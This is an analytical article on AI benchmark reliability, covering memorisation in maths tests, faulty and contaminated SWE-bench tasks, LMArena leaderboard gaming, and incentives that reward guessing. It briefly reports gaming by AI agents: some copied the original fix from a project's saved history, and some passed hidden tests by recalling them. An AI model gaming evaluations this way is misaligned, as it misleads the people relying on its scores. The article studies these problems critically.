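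Data from the original paper also suggest that arithmetic errors can't explain the whole drop. The chat version of Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8. So some small models from 2024 probably relied on familiar problems, though fewer than the paper implied. The rerun included no model above 30 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points in the original results.

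### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses lowered scores by far more than chance would explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The ICLR Blogposts critique found a significant drop in every model and called these results the most interesting in the paper.

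*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun posted on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Scores again fell sharply on the full set. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, because a reader might take that as the price to use. On those 117 problems, the three models lost 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

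On this account, the models treated the numbers in a school problem as relevant, which they usually are. That is a fair defence of many wrong answers, but the filter may also have removed evidence of a real weakness. GPT-5.5 is likely to label a clause as relevant if the clause misleads it, so its audit could have kept only the clauses that models find easy. A second auditor, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops in score were still insignificant, which eases this concern. But the two auditors often disagreed, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. Testing the clauses on people would show which ones are really ambiguous.

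### A small edit that changes the method

When only the numbers in a problem change, the same method still solves it, so a model can pass by applying a method it has memorised. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect this. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and made two edited versions of each, changing as few words as possible. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one.

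In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The chance that the three were sitting next to each other is 10 in 120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must have been sitting between the other two. Only a third of the possible orders satisfy this, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new problem as the old one and answered 1/12.

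| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The simple edits barely lowered the strongest models' scores, but they did expose memorisation in MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's practice set, which developers may train on, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set.

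The hard edits lowered every model's score, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these edits also made the problems harder. Their analysis of the wrong answers is better evidence of memorisation. They examined 20 errors by o1-mini and attributed about 40% to a remembered method or assumption that no longer applied. If that share held for all of o1-mini's failures on the hard problems, such errors would account for roughly 9 percentage points of its lost score. Twenty errors are a small sample, but they show a real weakness in a model whose score had not fallen under the simple edits.

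These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Since then, models have proved previously unproved theorems, which requires noticing when a familiar method fails. Those proofs don't show how often models still misapply familiar methods to ordinary problems.

### Exams written after the training cutoff

A new competition gives testers difficult questions that no model can have trained on. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* tested 11 of the best reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. These models had impressive scores on AIME, a competition in which only the final answer counts, but the study found "substantial limitations" on the olympiad, which requires full proofs.

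The olympiad problems were new, but they also required proofs, which aren't graded on AIME, so memorisation may not explain the contrast. A model can get full credit on AIME by reaching the right number through a faulty argument, while a grader of proofs would reject the same work.

Within four months, at least one system had largely overcome this limitation. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems were also new, so leaked solutions can't explain the result. The March and July tests used different problems and systems, so comparing them doesn't show how fast models improved. But failure on new problems in March 2025 was a poor guide to what language models could do by July.

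### Where large drops remain

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, March 2026) still found large drops. Reddy and Karmakar took 100 MMLU exam questions in six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One used different words, and the other described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. On the indirect version, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 77.1% to 62.5% and Qwen3-235B from 83.3% to 68.8%. Both models' scores fell almost as much on the version that was simply reworded.

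Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives an interval of about 2 to 27 points for Llama's drop. An indirect description also adds a step, since the reader must first work out what it refers to. GPT-4o's score did not drop, perhaps because it had written the new versions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing. That is implausibly low for a strong reasoning model and suggests that the software misread its answers. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

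MGSM-Pro applies the GSM-Symbolic method to school mathematics in nine languages. According to its abstract, on Kosei Uemura's page at Mila, a Canadian research institute, scores also drop sharply in many languages with little text online when the digits in the questions change.

### Brittle patterns or inflated scores

Small changes to maths questions mostly do little harm to the best models' scores. On GSM1k, on GSM-Symbolic's new numbers and on MATH-Perturb's simple edits, the best models lost a few points at most, while several small models lost 5 to 12. These results count against the strong sceptical view, stated in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), that language models have no true mathematical understanding and solve problems only by complex pattern matching. If that were so, small changes should hurt strong models as well as weak ones.

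This fits the more modest view that memorisation inflates weaker models' scores and explains little of the strongest models' results. Results on longer problems also fit this view. Mirzadeh and colleagues added two more conditions to a set of problem templates, including one about the price of a phone call. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 44.8%, while o1-preview's went from 92.7% to 94.0%. A model that could only copy familiar solutions should have struggled with the extra steps.

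The sceptics still have a point about the limits of these tests. School mathematics is now too easy to reveal much about a leading model, and new problems that follow an old pattern can't distinguish a broad skill from a narrow one. Hard edits can, but only if testers know how much harder the new problems are. Zhang and colleagues timed people on both versions of their test. Timing people on the original and edited MATH-Perturb problems would show how much of o1-mini's 16-point drop reflects the new problems being harder for people too.

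## Why did OpenAI abandon two coding benchmarks?

Repairing real software is much harder than school mathematics, and a tester can check a repair by running the program. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on such repairs. OpenAI helped make a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting those scores in February 2026. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. Both benchmarks contained many faulty tests, and models had memorized some of the answers.

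### From a bug report to a test item

Programmers who maintain open-source software mostly discuss it publicly on GitHub. A user describes a bug or a missing feature in a post called an issue. A developer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, and often adds tests, which are short programs that check the new behaviour. SWE-bench contains 2,294 resolved issues from 12 popular Python projects, along with the pull requests that resolved them.

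An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to edit the code without seeing the tests or the original fix. The grader runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

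The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix may fail them even if it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function ignored a setting named `copy` and asked whether there was a reason. The developers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires the software to display a warning with exact wording. They had settled that wording in a discussion that the agent never sees.

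OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how autonomous its models were becoming, but feared that flawed tasks made them look weaker than they were. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the rest, OpenAI kept as many of the harder tasks as possible and picked others at random to make a 500-task set called SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible ones.

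The review did not address contamination, and OpenAI warned at the time that the web text used to train models probably included the tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) also rated the risk as high. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. But Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

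### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models' limits or faults in the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

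In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details that the description never mentioned. One task involves Pylint, a code checker that comes with a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs. The task is to make the diagrams show the types that programmers have declared for their variables. The developer who made this change wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that produces correct diagrams with a differently named helper, or with no helper, fails with an import error.

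In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. For example, one task described only one bug in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, but the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362. Brand and Denain had also inspected 40 hard tasks and found faults in 14, or 35%, although they set out to judge strictly. Reviewers evidently disagree about how much an agent should be able to guess.

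### What the models remembered

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and also mentions that hidden tests will check the new behaviour. Django introduced the parameter in version 4.1, after the code in the task was written, so the model was using knowledge of later changes to Django.

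To find out how common such recall was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns per task to try different prompts. All three tested models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes.

Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Gemini received only a task's ID and returned the corrected rule for valid Django usernames, character for character. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. Its answer also covered a missing password, which is in the original fix but not in the hint. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. But the original fix deleted those lines, so an agent taking the test could have read them in the code it was given.

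### Why the two faults make each other worse

Remembering the fixes adds little to a strong model's score on sound tasks, because it would solve most of them anyway. But on a task like the Pylint one, even a strong model that has not seen the fix will almost always fail, because the description doesn't give any hint of the right function name. A model that remembers the name can pass a test that a better programmer without that memory would fail.

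Suppose two equally good models each solve 397 of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no fault, or 95%. If neither passes any of the 82 faulty tasks, both score 79.4% overall. If one has memorized enough hidden details to pass 31 of the faulty tasks, it scores 85.6%, about six points higher, despite being no better at programming. As models improve, fewer sound tasks remain unsolved, so more of any further gain has to come from the faulty ones. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting them.

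### How much of the score was memory?

OpenAI's examples establish that models remembered some tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Other researchers have tried to measure it.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, but none of the code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks, while no model exceeded 53% on issues from seven other popular Python projects. Some issues mention the file, but after the researchers removed every issue containing a file path or import statement, o3 still got 70% right on Verified, compared with 47% on the other projects.

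In another test, the researchers showed models the lines just before each passage that the original fix had changed. In 31.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 wrote at least one passage exactly as it appeared in the fix.

Memory probably explains much of this, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. OpenAI's reviewers had selected the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess. The other projects include PyTorch and pandas, which are so large that the right file is harder to guess. Many fixes are only a few lines long, so a good model will reproduce some of them without having seen them. An agent taking the real test can also search the code, so remembering where a file is may save it time without changing whether it succeeds.

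Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect on the score itself. They wrote software that disguises a project without changing what it does. It rewords the issue, gives new names to the project's files and functions, changes the order of definitions and rewrites the code near the bug. For example, `QuerySet`, a central part of Django, might become `LedgerSuite`. All four models they tested did worse on the disguised projects:

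| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini's score would probably drop less on the whole benchmark, because the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, new names alone lowered the score by 6 to 7 points, while rewording the issue lowered it by at most 2. The disguise also made agents work longer. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

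Unfamiliar names could make the work harder. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them with or without the disguise. This suggests that the new names didn't make the tasks harder, but the sample is small. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same share as on Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could have hidden a drop of that size.

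These drops also reflect both recall of particular fixes and general familiarity with the code. A programmer who has used Django for years would slow down too if someone renamed everything in it. Familiarity with Django is useful to people who work on Django, but not to a company whose code is private. The 6 to 14 points are therefore best read as the advantage of working on famous code, an unknown part of which comes from memorised answers.

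Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the claim that public data makes the benchmark invalid. Press argues that models cannot have memorised the answers because they scored close to 0% at first. The fixes were already public then, so this is a good argument against the view that the scores are only recall, but a weaker one against the claim that recall adds several points. Early models were bad at working in large projects, so having memorised a few lines might not have helped them, and newer models may have memorised more. In Liang's completion test, the share of tasks with an exact match rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.

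### The same trouble with SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, from Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, made the same switch on its public dashboard. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* attributes the switch to models approaching the ceiling on Verified.

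Scale had tried to prevent both of Verified's faults. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale hoped this would deter companies from training on the code. Human experts also added lists of requirements to the task descriptions and, for some tasks, specified the interface the new code should have.

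On the 731 public tasks, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models explain only part of the rise. GPT-5 scored the 23.3%, but a later table from Scale lists it at 41.8%. Most models in that table could take up to 250 turns with no spending limit, while others were limited to 50 turns and a capped budget, so looser limits probably account for most of GPT-5's 18-point gain.

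OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that Pro had many of the same faults as Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task in which the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two.

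Many of the broken tasks must still have been passable. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 28% of the broken ones. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 42%.

Some of these passes probably came from tests that accept incomplete work. Models may also have remembered the hidden requirements or looked up the solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, dropped Pro from its coding index in June because some models copied the fix from the project's saved history. Testers can prevent this by deleting all history after the date of the issue and cutting off network access, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes.

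### Strict tests and weak tests

A strict test rejects correct work and lowers the score, while a weak test accepts wrong work and raises it. Suppose that a model really solves a share *s* of the tasks. The grader wrongly rejects a share *r* of its correct solutions and wrongly accepts a share *a* of the others. Its score is

score = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated how often Pro's graders were wrong. It ran ten agent configurations on 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a language model judge the results. VentureBeat reported that, by this estimate, Pro's graders had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones.

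At those rates, a model that really solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, and one that solves 80% would score 62.5%. The two errors cancel out for a model that solves about 26%. They also shrink the differences between models, so a real lead of ten points shows up as less than seven.

Even a perfect model would score only 76% under these rates, but the top score on Pro was already 80.3%. Either the estimate from 30 tasks overstated the strictness, or the best models met hidden requirements that the others missed. They could have recalled those requirements or guessed well what a developer would write.

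The original SWE-bench also has weak tests. Its grader runs only the test files that developers changed for the original fix, as *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out, so an agent can break something that another file checks and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on Verified in which an average of 7.8% of the passing solutions were wrong. It also cites a manual review of 251 solutions, which found that the issue had already contained the complete fix in about a third of cases. Brand and Denain do not count this as a fault, because people who report real bugs often suggest how to fix them. (Whether a passing solution is good enough to use is a separate matter.)

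### Who audits the auditor?

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, and its coding agent, Codex, had scored poorly on Pro. On Artificial Analysis's index, Codex running GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and overtook that of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro a month later.

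This justifies checking OpenAI's findings, but it is a poor reason to dismiss them. Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for a different fault, and Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark to promote, had found errors in Pro's graders by May. Some of the evidence is also public, so anyone can confirm, for example, that the Pylint tests import a function that isn't named in the issue.

The totals are harder to check because OpenAI has not released the task-by-task labels from either of its 2026 audits. In 2024 it released its reviewers' ratings for every task they had screened. Ganhotra (2026) complains about the missing labels in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, and proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would have to report how people reviewed the tasks and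 what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a second score for that part.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one, Expert-SWE, without describing what was in it. Companies already collect some of the information a trail would need. Anthropic, for instance, said in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in Verified and Pro.

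An audit trail could make a benchmark easier to game, since developers could train their models to meet the hidden requirements it lists. The risk is small for SWE-bench Verified, because its fixes and tests are already public. If OpenAI released the labels for the 82 faulty tasks, other developers could recalculate their scores on the remaining 418, and readers could see which models kept their lead.

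## How do leaderboards change what laboratories build?

OpenAI's verdicts on SWE-bench mattered because developers compete for the top score on whichever tests the field follows. Leaderboards publicly rank models by benchmark score or by users' votes. A high rank brings attention and money, so laboratories build their models partly to rank well.

### How shared tests came to organise the field

Speech recognition had some of the first shared tests. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, as one of the oldest benchmark datasets. In 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran its first speech-to-text benchmark, and the most advanced AI systems did no better than supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a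 Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links that result to a 25-year slump in interest and funding. One test could hardly have caused the whole slump, but it gave funders a number to act on.

Another benchmark, an image-labelling test called ImageNet, helped to end the slump. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers easily beat the other programs on it and set off the surge of research now known as deep learning. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) describe the history of benchmarking as one of collaboration and standardisation as well as competition. Rival groups can compare results only if they agree on the data and the scoring rule.

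A top score makes it easier for academic researchers to publish. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method mainly by beating the best existing score. Companies advertise their scores to customers and cite them to shareholders, as Moritz Hardt notes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging "billions of dollars of investment" by scores on a single chatbot leaderboard.

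### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A benchmark score may track ability well while nobody is trying to raise it. Once a high rank is worth money, a laboratory can raise its rank either by improving its model or by doing something that improves only the score, and it will often choose whichever is easier.

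A laboratory can raise a model's score without a matching rise in ability in at least three ways. It can train on the test itself, deliberately or by accident, which is called contamination. It can train for the test's type of task, for example by adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data before a multiple-choice exam. Or it can leave the training alone, test several versions of a model and publish only the best result, much as someone making a demonstration might film many attempts and show one. Most researchers condemn the first practice but disagree about the other two.

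### The best of 27

LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each chatbot a rating *R* based on whom it beat and how strong those opponents were. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

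P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points means winning 53%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests. It found that LMArena let companies enter unreleased variants under code names, see how each one scored, and publish only the score of the variant they released. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard. Google had 10, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena.

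Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Each measured rating equals the true rating plus a normally distributed random error. The chance that one rating is less than two standard errors too high is 0.9772, so the chance that this is true of all 27 is 0.9772²⁷, or about 0.54. There is therefore a 46% chance that at least one of 27 equally good variants will score two or more standard errors above its true rating. On average, the best of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors too high.

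To turn this into points, one needs the standard error of a rating. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, it is roughly 347/√*n* after *n* votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The expected gains from luck alone are then:

| Identical variants tested | Best score, in standard errors above the truth | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
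| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

These gains are small, since a model with a 22-point lead wins only about 53% of its contests. But they can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

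### LMArena's reply

LMArena, now called Arena, rejected much of this in *Our response*. It said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that large laboratories tested more because they built more models. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of that noise.

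Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. It objected that the researchers had simulated the gain using variants whose true quality differed by an arbitrary amount. Their paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. No single assumption about the variants could produce both figures, because testing more of them should raise the gain. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

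Arena added that the bias fades after release as new users vote. If luck in the first 2,000 votes makes a model's score 10 points too high, another 2,000 votes will cut the excess to about 5. But by then the company has already announced the model's launch-day rank.

In the same reply, Arena announced changes to its rules. It would mark retired models as retired and state that every company may test several variants. If a company had tested more than 10 in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. Arena defended publishing results only for publicly available models. Under the new rule, a company can still test 10 variants without any label, and with 2,000 votes each, luck would add about 12 points to the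 best score.

### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives companies users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from LMArena's contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights received 29.7% between them. A company that connects its own model to the site sees every prompt the model receives, but the developer of a model that someone else hosts can request only a fifth of the data. Some companies' models also appeared much more often than others'. On its busiest day, a model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

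Arena replied that open models had received 40.9% of the contests, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mainly because the lower one covers only models whose developers also publish their code and data. Adding the other models with public weights brings the paper's total to about 39%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is sensible for a popular website, but it gives the developers of those models more data to help them stay ahead.

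To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained a model on three mixtures of examples of the same total size. As the share of LMArena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results correlate almost perfectly with LMArena's ratings. But that correlation was observed among ordinary models, and it may not hold for a model trained on this kind of data, which would be another case of Goodhart's law. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can train for the leaderboard's style of prompt, but weaker evidence of how many rating points that would bring.

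### The two versions of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" for the model called Maverick. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the ranked version's contests, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

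In a statement that Willison (2025) republished, LMArena promised to update its policies and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the ranked version of Llama 4 "to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden custom versions and that Meta had named this one "Experimental". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

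Fresh votes would have reduced the effect of luck, but they would not have corrected this ranking, because visitors to the site really did prefer the custom version's answers. Its high rating accurately reflected that preference but was misleading about the different model that Meta gave to everyone else.

### Training for the type of task

Meta tuned a model to the preferences of one group of leaderboard voters and then released a different one. More commonly, developers prepare the model they release for the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They do not consider it cheating, since a developer who wants a model to answer questions has good reason to train it on questions. But it makes models hard to compare, because some have had much more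 of this training than others.

They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on the MMLU exam and the GSM8K school mathematics problems. From late 2023, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding questions and answers to pretraining data. The researchers therefore compared models from before and after November 2023, allowing for the computing power that went into each. They fitted the formula

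*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is its pretraining computation, *c* is the amount of computation at which it starts to beat guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and measured the lead again. They also gave this practice only to some copies of the older models, to see whether it would recreate the gap.

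| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same two groups after further equal practice | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, help to separate practice from memorised questions. Testers usually score them by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. With this scoring, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the newer models had apparently learned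 how to handle multiple-choice questions. Similarly, their lead on MMLU fell to 0.8 points when the researchers hid the options.

Before the models were given equal practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 models for the same amount of computation, and an older family called Pythia did no better than guessing on either test. After equal practice, accuracy rose with computation in almost the same way for all three families.

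Newer models could still be better than older ones. They got little more out of each unit of computing power, but many of them used far more of it. Some were also cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took about as much computation to train but has nearly nine times as many parameters. Giving models equal practice can also hide a real difference between them. If one student has learned algebra and another has not, a course may bring them to the same level, but the first student was better at algebra before the course.

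The researchers compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers would likewise let every model be prepared for the test.

Suitable practice material can be hard to find, and different material gives different results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, instead let the model practise on the test questions without their answers. The model first trains on a single solved example. It then answers each test question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards its most frequent answer. Before this preparation, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by 27 points on average, but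 afterwards the gap almost vanished. Models that had learned from DeepSeek's much stronger R1 kept a lead, so their training had probably added something beyond familiarity with the task.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were gains in familiarity with the task. But they tested Qwen2.5, which had almost certainly memorised much of MATH-500, one of the tests they used, so their preparation may have drawn out stored answers as well as skill. They checked that the gains extended to a half of MATH-500 on which the model had not practised, but this could not rule out that Qwen2.5 had memorised both halves. They also report a similar pattern for Llama models, which is better evidence for their view.

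### Rewards for guessing

The scoring rule also affects what developers train for. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess has an expected score of 0.1 points and "I don't know" scores zero, so always guessing gives the higher expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that rewarding guesses is one reason language models still produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

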